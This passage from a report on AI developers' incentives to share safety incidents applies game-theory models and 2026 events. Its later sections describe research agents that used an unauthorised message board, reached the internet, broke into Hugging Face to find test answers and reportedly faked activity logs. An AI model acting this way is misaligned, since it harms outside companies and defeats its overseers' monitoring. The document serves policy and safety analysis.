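This benefits the firm, whose expected cost falls from about 1.89 to 1.75, but it may not benefit anyone else. The loss in the model is the firm's own, and Gordon and colleagues left harm to outsiders out of their calculation of social cost. Outsiders can be harmed, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agent escaped. If they bear much of the harm, members can be content with a sharing arrangement that leaves the public slightly less safe.

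Forcing members to share would not fully solve the problem, because each firm would still ignore the protection its spending gives the other. In one of the paper's examples, firm 1 must share a quarter of its information and firm 2 must share half. The firms then spend about 13.1 in total, while 14.9 would minimise their joint costs. To reach that minimum, firm 2 would need to spend 8.4 instead of 6.3, because it shares more of its information, and firm 1 would need to spend slightly less than it does.

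### Charging members for each other's losses

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues proposed that the sharing body charge each member for the other members' actual losses. Each member would also receive a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the others could expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount.

Suppose firm 2 would lose 100 from a breach, and the probability of a breach under ideal behaviour is 5%. The body pays firm 1 a fixed 5 and charges it 100 whenever firm 2 has a breach. If firm 1 does its part, its expected charge is 5, which equals the fixed payment. If it withholds a warning and firm 2's risk rises to 10%, its expected charge rises to 10. Withholding therefore costs each firm an expected 5, so firm 1 has as much reason as firm 2 to prevent the breach.

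For this to work, the custodian would have to verify the size of every loss. To set the subsidy, it would also have to know how each member's risk depends on its own spending and on what the others share. A mistake in the subsidy would leave the body with a surplus or a deficit, and members might quit if the subsidy were too small. It would not weaken the incentive to share, because the amount does not depend on what the member does. Members would also need some idea of how much their information reduces the others' risk.

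The custodian would probably learn about a loss from the firm that suffered it, but getting firms to admit losses is the problem the scheme is meant to solve. A firm that reports a loss gets no compensation and may be embarrassed. But it could gain by overstating the loss, since its competitors would pay.

AI incidents fit the scheme poorly in other ways. Google said that its model's three break-ins did no harm, so the charge for them would have been zero. A training error that makes a model harder to monitor may be important without causing any measurable financial loss. When an agent breaks into an outside company's systems, most of the loss may fall on a firm that does not belong to the body. The custodian could charge members for harm to outsiders too, but the scheme would then be closer to a liability system than a sharing arrangement.

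### When sharing softens competition

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2004) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which the two firms sell competing products. The firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Customers notice security and buy more from a firm they trust.

When a firm shares, demand for its rival's product rises, because customers know that the rival's security benefits from the information. Demand for the firm's own product falls, because news of its breaches may leak. Sharing therefore looks at first like a gift to a competitor. But a rival with more demand raises its price, which allows the firm to raise its own. The firm keeps increasing what it shares until

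2b₁ × (demand it loses by sharing a little more) = b₂ × (demand its rival gains)

Here b₁ measures how strongly customers react to a firm's own price, and b₂ how strongly they react to the rival's price. If the products do not compete, b₂ is 0 and the firm shares nothing. The more easily customers can substitute one product for the other, the more the firm gains from softening price competition, and the more it shares.

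An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that b₁ is 1, security investment is fixed, and a firm sharing a proportion s of its information loses 0.2s² in demand while its rival gains 0.5s + 0.05s². The firm shares nothing when b₂ is 0, 26% of its information when b₂ is 0.4, and 56% when b₂ is 0.8. Both firms would earn more if both shared everything, so each shares too little even when b₂ is 0.8. Gal-Or and Ghose found the same shortfall in their general model.

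| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm's own security does | Prevents losses | Also attracts customers |
| What a partner's information does | Reduces the need for the firm's own spending | Raises demand and makes further investment cheaper |
| Harm from sharing | None | Leaks reduce demand |
| How a partner reacts to more sharing | Spends less | Shares and invests more |
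| Outcome | The firms never both share | Both share, but too little |

Gal-Or and Ghose attributed the difference mainly to demand. In the earlier model, a firm that already has enough protection gains nothing from more, so it cuts its own investment when it receives protection for free. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, more security increases sales, so the firm has a reason to keep investing. If one firm commits to sharing first, its partner has reason to do less in the earlier model but to match it in Gal-Or and Ghose's.

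The hopeful result holds only if a firm's investment does not take too many customers from its rival and the shared information does not greatly lower the rival's cost per sale. If that cost falls too far, the rival can afford to undercut the firm that helped it. Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms then share less and behave more like the free riders in the earlier model.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

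Some safety information replaces a developer's own work, much as Gordon and colleagues assumed. A member that receives a collection of jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, for example, can spend less time looking for them. But a warning about an unsuspected danger can prompt a member to do more work. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search test records that it might not otherwise have checked. Gordon and colleagues noted that a firm would spend more if shared information made its own spending more useful, but they called this possibility unrealistic. It seems realistic enough for incident reports, so the fear that reports make other members complacent is probably overstated.

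In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, customers reward firms according to how much they share. Such rewards are harder to find among AI developers, because customers of the Forum's members cannot see how much each member shares. Developers also sell much of their output to other companies that build products on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled such a supply chain and found that competition generally pushes the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer that supplies the AI model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of making the model safer.

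Softer price competition may not be much of a reward either. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm benefits from a stronger rival because the rival raises its prices. A stronger AI developer might instead spend the extra revenue on its next model. Some safety costs also grow with sales, such as the cost of checking every request for misuse. Sharing a better method of checking would lower a rival's cost per sale, which could lead it to cut its prices.

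In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) instead held security spending fixed, so no firm could cut back, and assumed that the harm disclosure does to a firm's reputation and business outweighs the goodwill it earns. Under these assumptions, firms that deal with each other only once share nothing. This harm probably does more to deter a developer from admitting to a break-in than the chance that a rival will relax its own security.

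### When a rival has an accident

Gordon and colleagues assumed that a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits. They acknowledged that a firm that profits from a rival's breach would, for that reason alone, have an incentive to withhold information. Conversely, a firm that suffers from its rivals' accidents has a reason to warn them.

In the case above, shared information cut a firm's risk from 10% to 5%. If an accident at that firm would cost its partner 100 in lost trust and new regulation, sharing is worth 5 to the partner. If the accident would bring the partner 20 in new business, sharing costs it 1. In the simplest version of the model, neither effect matters, because the firm that receives the information cuts its spending until its risk returns to its original level. A developer that fears its rivals' accidents should therefore care whether they use its warnings to become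 safer or to save money.

AI developers can gain from a rival's trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed a deal with the US Department of War, which had fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's model. On 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the previous day, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The same day, Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026). By the end of May, ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants had fallen from more than half to 46.4% (Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*), so users evidently have alternatives.

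But that was a political dispute, and customers knew that Anthropic had taken the other side. After an accident, customers may not know whether a competitor is any safer. OpenAI's rivals turned out to have had break-ins too.

People also tend to blame AI in general for what one system does. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments in which about 1,400 Americans read about an assistant at work that either deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure. In the first experiment, misconduct by a chatbot lowered readers' opinions of chatbots in general, and misconduct by a human assistant lowered their opinions of human assistants. In the second, the assistant had a name, and the researchers asked about all AIs or all humans. The misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs, but no longer of humans.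 The experiments measured attitudes towards an invented case, and participants were not choosing between companies, so the results are weak evidence about sales.

Regulation spreads the damage more directly. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the *Washington Examiner* reported on a bill in the House of Representatives that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Other firms feared a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Within days, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter against such a ban, and dozens of companies then formed an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence (Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). The escaped model was closed, so the companies most worried about new rules included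 some that had no part in the accident.

An embarrassing lapse at one company may send customers to its rivals, while an accident serious enough to change the law can hurt them all. Developers therefore have more reason to warn each other about serious dangers, but that reason may still be weak. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps others defend against an accident that would hurt both the developer and its rival. But the rival may also infer from the warning that the developer is ahead, and speed up its own research. In the model, the developers with the most valuable leads therefore withhold warnings more often.

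In Ding's numerical illustration, a developer would lose 25 in an accident and a warning would make the accident 3 percentage points less likely, so the warning is worth 0.75 to the developer. Preparing a warning costs between 0 and 12. With no outside reward, Ding's formulas imply that only about 3% of the advanced developers with such evidence would publish it, and about 5% of the others. The inputs are invented, so the percentages are not a forecast, but a developer has little reason to report if each report only slightly reduces the chance of an accident, even when the shared loss would be large.

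Ding found that developers report more if they can also warn defenders through a channel that the rival cannot see. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange cannot protect its members this way, because the other members are the rivals. But members deal with each other repeatedly, and Naghizadeh and Liu found that firms that are patient enough can then keep sharing, even if each has only an imperfect idea of what the others have disclosed.

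## When repeated dealings keep members contributing

A firm that withholds a report may later receive less from the others. This keeps firms sharing if they are patient enough, and how patient they must be depends on how much a firm gives up by sharing a report, the number of members and the chance that the others notice a missing report. An example with invented numbers can show how much each factor matters.

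### Six firms with one incident each

Six AI developers belong to a body that passes incident reports among its members. Each firm has one incident to report per period, perhaps a quarter of a year. A firm that files a report loses c = 3 in staff time, embarrassment and legal exposure, and each of the other five gains v = 1. The gain represents faster learning from failures and fewer repeated mistakes, the benefits that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) attributes to incident sharing.

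| What happens in the period | What the firm gets |
|---|---|
| All six firms report | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The firm stays silent and the other five report | 5 |
| The firm reports and the other five stay silent | −3 |
| Nobody reports | 0 |

This is a six-player prisoner's dilemma. A firm saves 3 by not reporting, whatever the others do, but all six firms are better off if everyone reports than if nobody does.

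Each firm gives up 1 to launch the body and gains goodwill worth 3, whatever it later reports. Joining therefore yields a net gain of 2 even if no firm ever files a report.

### How much the future must matter

Suppose that every member sees who reported at the end of each period, and that the pool ends permanently the first time a member fails to report. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a firm values next period's gains relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 1 next period is worth 0.9 now, and the same gain one period later is worth 0.81.

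A firm that always reports gets 2 in every period, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) today. A firm that stays silent gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Reporting is better if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means that δ must be at least 0.6. For n firms, the condition is

δ ≥ c / ((n − 1)v)

The right-hand side is the cost of a report divided by the value of the reports a firm receives. The smaller this ratio is, the less patient the members need to be.

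A period here is the time a firm can stay silent before the others respond, and its length affects whether the firm keeps reporting. Suppose a firm values next year's gains half as much as this year's. If members compare contributions once a year, its δ is 0.5 and it stops reporting. If they compare contributions every quarter, with costs and benefits spread evenly over the year, its δ is about 0.84 and it continues.

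The discount factor also falls when a firm doubts that the exchange will matter to it next period. A developer might have an ordinary discount factor of 0.95 but see a 40% chance each period of gaining a decisive lead, after which it would no longer need the others' reports. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, just below the threshold, so it would stop reporting now, before it had the lead. With a fixed closing date, no firm would report in any period. None would report in the last period, so none would lose future reports by staying silent in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

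Enough patience makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every firm expects the other five to stay silent, each does best to stay silent too, however patient it is. Suppose instead that a firm expects the other five either all to start reporting or all to stay silent. At δ = 0.9, it should make the first report if it thinks the chance that they start is at least one in six (about 17%). At δ = 0.7, that chance would have to be at least about 64%. Less patient firms therefore need to be more confident that the others will report before starting.

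### When a missing report may go unnoticed

Now suppose that the others discover a withheld report only with probability q, and end the pool if they do. Withholding saves the firm c today. With probability q, it also costs the firm everything it would have gained from next period on. The firm reports if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

q × δ((n − 1)v − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c

or, rearranged,

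q ≥ c(1 − δ) / (δ((n − 1)v − c))

At δ = 0.9, the future of the pool is worth 18 to each firm, so q must be at least 3/18, or about 0.17. Members that value the future this much can cooperate even if they fail to detect five out of six withheld reports.

This result is sensitive to the cost of reporting, however. If a report costs 4 instead of 3, the required probability rises to 0.44. The higher cost makes silence more tempting and halves each firm's gain from the pool, so a firm has less to lose if the others discover its silence.

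By the same calculation, a firm will report an incident that is much worse than usual only if reporting it costs no more than 18q, where q is the probability that the others would discover its silence. If that probability is one half, the firm reports incidents that cost it up to 9. Even if discovery is certain, the firm withholds any incident that costs more than 18. For a training error that leaves no trace outside the developer, q may be close to zero, so the firm would withhold it even if reporting cost little.

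Delayed detection has a similar effect. If a firm's silence is always discovered, but only after k periods, the firm can collect 5 in each of those periods before the pool ends. Reporting is then better only if δᵏ ≥ 0.6. At δ = 0.9, the pool survives a delay of four periods but not five.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a comparable limit in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two AI firms choosing how fast to develop. Each firm can race or hold its capabilities to the level that safety work has reached, and it sees its rival's internal progress only after a lag. For a middle range of disaster risk, mutual restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough, because a firm that races unseen builds a lead that it keeps after its rival responds. Restraint fails at any lag when the risk is low enough, and can last at any lag when the risk is high enough. The model covers development speed,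 not reports, but it supports the view that whether a promise holds can depend on how soon rivals discover a breach.

### When silence may be innocent

So far every firm has had an incident in every period, so silence has always meant that a firm was withholding something, but real developers have quiet periods. If a firm has an even chance of an incident in any quarter, an honest firm will have nothing to report all year one time in 16. In a group of six honest firms, at least one will have an empty record in about a third of years. If the members treated an empty year as proof of withholding, they would often punish an honest firm.

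In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied this difficulty in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep the price up. Each member sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean another member has overproduced or only that demand was weak. In the model, the members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then resume cooperating.

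In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, so the members can work out that a low price reflects weak demand. They punish each other anyway, because if they overlooked low prices, a firm could overproduce without risk and the agreement would fall apart. Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars can help keep a cartel going, whereas economists had tended to read them as a sign that firms were trying and failing to collude. They thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted the model well. In their illustration, which uses figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a breakdown happens about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

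The reporting pool can use the same device. Suppose that an alarm, such as a rumour of a hidden break-in, goes off half the time when one member withholds (q = 0.5), and 5% of the time when everyone has reported (f = 0.05). After an alarm, the members stop sharing for K periods and then start again. Membership is then worth

V = 2 / (1 − δ + δf(1 − δᴷ))

and firms keep reporting if

δ(q − f)(1 − δᴷ)V ≥ 3

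At δ = 0.9, a suspension of six periods is just long enough to deter withholding. Membership is then worth 16.5, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms. Closing the pool for good after the first alarm would also deter withholding, but it would cut the value of membership to 13.8, since the first false alarm would end the pool. If the alarm detected withholding less than 29% of the time, even permanent closure would not deter it.

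The members can use a simple scheme. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that, in Green and Porter's setting, some of the best schemes that treat all members alike use only two levels of output. A reporting pool with two modes, sharing and suspended, has the same form.

It is harder to say how often members should judge each other. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that when partners see each other's conduct only imperfectly, more patience always makes cooperation easier, but shorter periods and faster release of the evidence make it harder if the partners are already patient. With perfect monitoring, all three changes have the same effect. The quiet firms suggest a reason for the difference. If an honest firm has a one-half chance of an incident each quarter, one empty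 quarter is very weak evidence that a firm is hiding something, but an honest firm has only a 1 in 256 chance of two empty years. Members that wait for better evidence make fewer mistakes, although they also let a dishonest firm receive reports for two years without contributing its own. Judging a firm quickly on a thin record may therefore do harm, even though it is useful to discover a hidden incident quickly.

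Cooperation also depends on the kind of evidence members receive. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) summarises earlier theory on groups that reward and punish all their members alike. It explains that when evidence arrives as occasional events, only events that suggest cheating help to sustain cooperation. A report suggests the opposite, that its author is cooperating. On this theory, a body that counts reports and never learns of withheld incidents could not hold its members to their promises by threatening a general suspension. It would need some source of evidence of cheating, like the outside researchers who traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents.

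When evidence points to an individual firm, punishing that firm is better than suspending cooperation for everyone. In their two-firm illustration, Naghizadeh and Liu assume a monitor that gives a fallible public verdict on each firm. If the verdict goes against only one firm, some of its future gains shift to the other, whereas a price war destroys value for everyone. Sufficiently patient firms can then come close to the full benefit of sharing, even though the monitor sometimes accuses an honest firm.

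### Smaller pools and unequal members

When a member leaves, each remaining member receives one fewer report, so it gains less and must be more patient to keep contributing. If a report costs 3, a pool of five can last only if δ is at least 0.75. A pool of four gives no net gain, because the three reports a member receives are worth exactly what its own report costs.

| Pool | Gain per firm when all report | Lowest δ if silence is seen | Lowest q at δ = 0.9 |
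|---|---|---|---|
| Six firms, report costs 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Six firms, report costs 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Five firms, report costs 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Four firms, report costs 3 | 0 | None | None |

One departure can therefore set off others. Suppose that five of the six firms have a discount factor of 0.7, and the sixth leaves because it expects to pull ahead soon. The remaining five were patient enough to sustain a pool of six but not a pool of five, so the pool collapses even though their own circumstances haven't changed.

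A technical leader may leave even if it is patient. Suppose it learns half as much from each report as the others do, because it has already seen most of the problems described. Five reports are then worth 2.5 to it, less than the 3 it loses by contributing its own, so it does better outside. Its rivals still value its report at 1 each, so they could compensate it for staying. If each of the five gave the leader 0.2 a period, in money or in lighter duties, the leader would gain 0.5 and each of the others would still gain 1.8, compared with 1 in a pool without it. But its membership would be precarious. If it received the compensation whether or not it had reported that period, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.86 to keep reporting, and a leader may well expect to need the others less over time.

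### When a rival's accident also hurts

The example has so far ignored what a firm gains when its warning prevents an accident at a rival. Let that gain be e for each rival that receives the report. The net cost of a report falls from c to

c − (n − 1)e

If e is 0.3, reporting leaves the firm 1.5 worse off on net, and a discount factor of 0.3 is more than enough to sustain the pool. If e is 0.6 or higher, the firm loses nothing on net by reporting, so it would report even if nobody else did and nobody could detect its silence.

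If firms profit from each other's accidents, e is negative, and even a small negative value greatly reduces what the pool is worth to each firm. When all six firms report, 25 warnings reach a given firm's rivals in every period, because its own report goes to all five and each rival's report goes to the other four. If each of these warnings reduced the firm's payoff by 0.08 through lost opportunities, the total loss would be 2, and the pool would be worth nothing to it. Whether developers fear or welcome each other's accidents may therefore matter more than how patient they are.

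### Ending the pool or excluding the silent firm

If the members can tell who withheld a report, they can exclude that firm instead of all stopping their own reports. That firm drops from 2 a period to 0 either way. The other members lose less by excluding it, since in a pool of five each drops from 2 to 1 instead of to 0.

Once all six firms have stopped reporting, the stop is easy to maintain, because a firm that reports alone loses 3. But a threat to stop forever is hard to believe, because all six could gain by agreeing to start again the day after the pool closes. A firm that expects them to do so has little to fear. A temporary stop is more credible, and it may be the only option when the members know that somebody withheld a report but not who.

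Permanent exclusion is credible only if the remaining five can carry on without the excluded firm, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.75. Below that, expelling one firm would close the pool. Even very patient members can credibly expel only one firm, because a pool of four is worth nothing.

The five may also be reluctant to punish. If the offender promises to start reporting again, each of them gains 1 a period by forgiving it. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, showed how a group can overcome this reluctance. In their model, one vote is enough to expel a member for a round, and the others expel anyone who fails to vote against a cheat. The whole group shares the benefit of leniency, but only lenient members are penalized for it, so each member votes to expel.

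Their result depends on two conditions that a reporting pool may not meet. A member must lose more from a round outside the group than it saves by cheating, and membership must be worth having even when nobody cooperates. In the six-firm example with δ = 0.9, a firm saves 3 by staying silent. It loses 1.8 if it goes one period without the others' reports and 3.4 if it goes two, so two periods are enough if the others always discover the silence. If they discover it half the time, exclusion has to last four periods. A single period would be enough if expulsion also cancelled the goodwill that the firm had earned by joining, so a public expulsion could be much shorter than a private one.

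An experiment suggests that people will use the power to expel others from a group. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let players vote to expel members of their group. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what the players could give, and the groups were significantly better off than groups without the vote. Players can vote sensibly only if they know who has withheld contributions, and a reporting body usually lacks that information.

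Often one member will know more than the rest, for instance because it shares a supplier with the silent firm. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, asked whether such a witness would speak up. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol deal with each other in pairs, and each sees only their own dealings. If everyone had to disclose everything, the threat of permanent shunning would support twice as much effort as the pairs could sustain separately. When people choose what to disclose, this advantage disappears. If Ann cheats Bob and Bob tells Carol, he and Carol both stop dealing with Ann for good, and they then have less reason to treat each other well. Bob does better to say nothing and cheat Carol while she still trusts him.

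The witness in the six-firm pool has a similar problem. If it keeps quiet and goes on reporting, it receives four reports and gains 1 a period. If it speaks up and the others expel the silent firm for good, its gain is the same, so it has no reason to make an enemy. If the exclusion is temporary and the firm reports again when it returns, the witness gains 2 a period from then on, which gives it a reason to reveal the offence. Ali and Miller likewise found that temporary exclusion can sustain more cooperation than permanent exclusion, provided that the players are patient enough or the group is large enough.

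Exclusion has a further drawback if the silent firm is also the least safe. That firm probably has the most incidents for others to learn from, and it most needs the warnings it would lose. Suppose again that each warning to a rival is worth e = 0.3 to every other member. Excluding the firm stops five warnings a period from reaching it, so each remaining member loses 1.5 a period. The members would do better to keep warning a firm that never reports than to exclude it permanently. A short exclusion may still be worth the loss if it gets the firm to report again. When e is 0.6 or more, the members don't need the threat because they already gain from reporting. At intermediate values such as 0.3, they need the threat but would lose by carrying it out.

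The members could instead keep sending an excluded firm urgent warnings and withhold the rest. This works only if urgent warnings make up a small part of the pool's value. If they made up half, the excluded firm would get 2.5 a period without contributing, more than the 2 it earned as a contributor, and it would prefer to be excluded. At δ = 0.9, urgent warnings can make up at most a third of the value, assuming that members always detect silence and that firms neither gain nor lose from rivals' accidents. The same limit applies to anything else an excluded firm can still learn, such as published research or rules that a regulator bases on the other firms' reports.

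In a reporting pool with patient members, then, the most believable punishment for failing to contribute is to exclude the firm temporarily, if the others can identify it. If they can't, the fallback is to suspend the whole pool temporarily.

### What the example leaves out

The thresholds are calculated from invented costs and values, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example also assumes that every report is complete and equally useful. A real member can send a vague report that counts as a contribution but gives the others little information, which may be harder to detect than silence. Reports can also overlap. If the five reports a firm receives repeat each other enough that together they are worth 4 instead of 5, the required discount factor rises from 0.6 to 0.75, as it would if a member left.

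Safety spending is fixed here, so unlike the firms in the two-firm model, members never cut their own work when they receive reports. The costs, benefits and membership also stay the same from one period to the next. Green and Porter needed similar stability in their cartel because its members had to know what to expect from each other. AI developers have much less stability. A firm that can't tell whether the pool will be worth 2 or nothing to it in two years can't reliably judge what a report is worth today.

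The six-firm example also assumes that reports do no harm. In Ding's model, a public warning can lead a rival to speed up its research. A developer whose only reason to warn is fear of a shared accident will do so only when the warning reduces the overall risk. If it is also rewarded for warning, it may warn even when this raises the risk. In Ding's illustration, a moderate reward for warnings left the chance of an accident 0.02 percentage points lower than if nobody could warn. Nearly doubling the reward left it 0.08 points higher than if nobody could warn, because every warning then set off a race. Goodwill in the six-firm example might have the same effect if it depended on the number of reports.

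Finally, the example counts only gains and losses to the six firms. Repeated dealings can hold members to whatever rule the group has adopted, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed that the threat of expulsion can enforce rules that leave everyone in the group worse off. Six developers could use that threat to enforce a rule that members tell each other about incidents but never tell a regulator, and could expel a firm for informing the public.

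## Incident reporting by AI developers

In the six-firm example, filing a report lowers a firm's payoff by 3 units, and staying silent lowers it only if the other firms find out. Events in 2026 allow a rough check of both assumptions, because several developers had similar incidents within months of each other. Some published their incidents within days of finding them, while others published only after a journalist contacted them.

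### What a report costs a firm and what it brings

A firm that records how its model caused harm may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a plaintiff must show harm to win damages and may be able to obtain a company's written records of harm through the courts. The risk seems to be growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other suits awaited the outcome, and McGregor sees the law on AI products moving the same way.

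OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The system was not running on those tests. Other developers can use that finding to decide where to put their own monitors, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it against OpenAI in court, which makes such findings risky to publish.

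Incident reports also expose a firm to press coverage and official investigation, and competitors may learn from them how far the firm's research has progressed. In July OpenAI revealed that it had been testing a model more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August it added that the two were of comparable scale. A rival could infer that OpenAI had found a way to get more capability from a model of about the same size.

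The expense of fixing the problem is separate from the costs of reporting it. After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it said caused significant cost and delay. A firm that kept quiet would have had the same flaws to repair. However, publicity makes it harder to skimp on repairs, so a firm that would rather skimp has another reason to stay silent.

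A firm that reports an incident first can give its own account of it, and may gain some influence over the rules. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company hoped its disclosures would help "inform shared standards and regulations" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Reporting can also bring practical help. After OpenAI came forward, it and Hugging Face investigated the breach together, and OpenAI told the software vendor about the flaw its models had exploited.

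### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and moved through them over a weekend. Its investigators reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

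Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions that it could have been a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted model that anyone could download, but does not mention a leading developer's own safety test. Commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company advised other defenders to have their own model ready.

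In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to communicate through a message board and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed some of the gaps, but the managers in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI then restarted its tests of the models' hacking skills. The agents reached the internet again and, between 10 and 12 July, broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

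OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, notified the company, and went public on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection.

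OpenAI told the public within about a day of understanding what had happened, but about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first warning signs. Legal deadlines for reporting usually run from when a firm discovers or becomes aware of an incident. They do little to make firms look harder for incidents, because a firm that looks less carefully discovers them later and so has a later deadline.

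On 28 July OpenAI said that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident. On 26 August it published a technical report, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At its request, they had also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

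### Whether state law required a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the Hugging Face breach and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

| Reportable category | Hugging Face breach |
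|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), causing death or bodily injury | Not met, because nobody was hurt |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Not met, for the same reason |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not met, because the damage was far smaller |
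| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The deception category is the only one that does not require harm, but all its conditions must hold at once. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had published enough about what the agents did. According to Mission Local, the August investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which made the deception condition easier to satisfy.

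The category also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to make the models deceive it or attack a real company.

The hardest condition to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot" and said the capabilities of current models made loss-of-control incidents possible. An official could cite those statements to argue that the condition was met, which gives firms another reason to choose their words carefully.

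California took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports 16 days later. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

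Developers may also have to decide whether a model was deceptive, and what that implies about catastrophic risk, before they have the evidence. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report, which in this case would have run out in early August, with much of the investigation still to come. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce the evidence, so a law should not require a firm to have it first. Even a compulsory report would have contained little, since existing state laws require not much more than the date and a short summary.

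SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. New York's shorter deadline will apply only to incidents that meet the shared definition, and the Hugging Face breach might not have met it under New York's law either.

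### What the European Union requires

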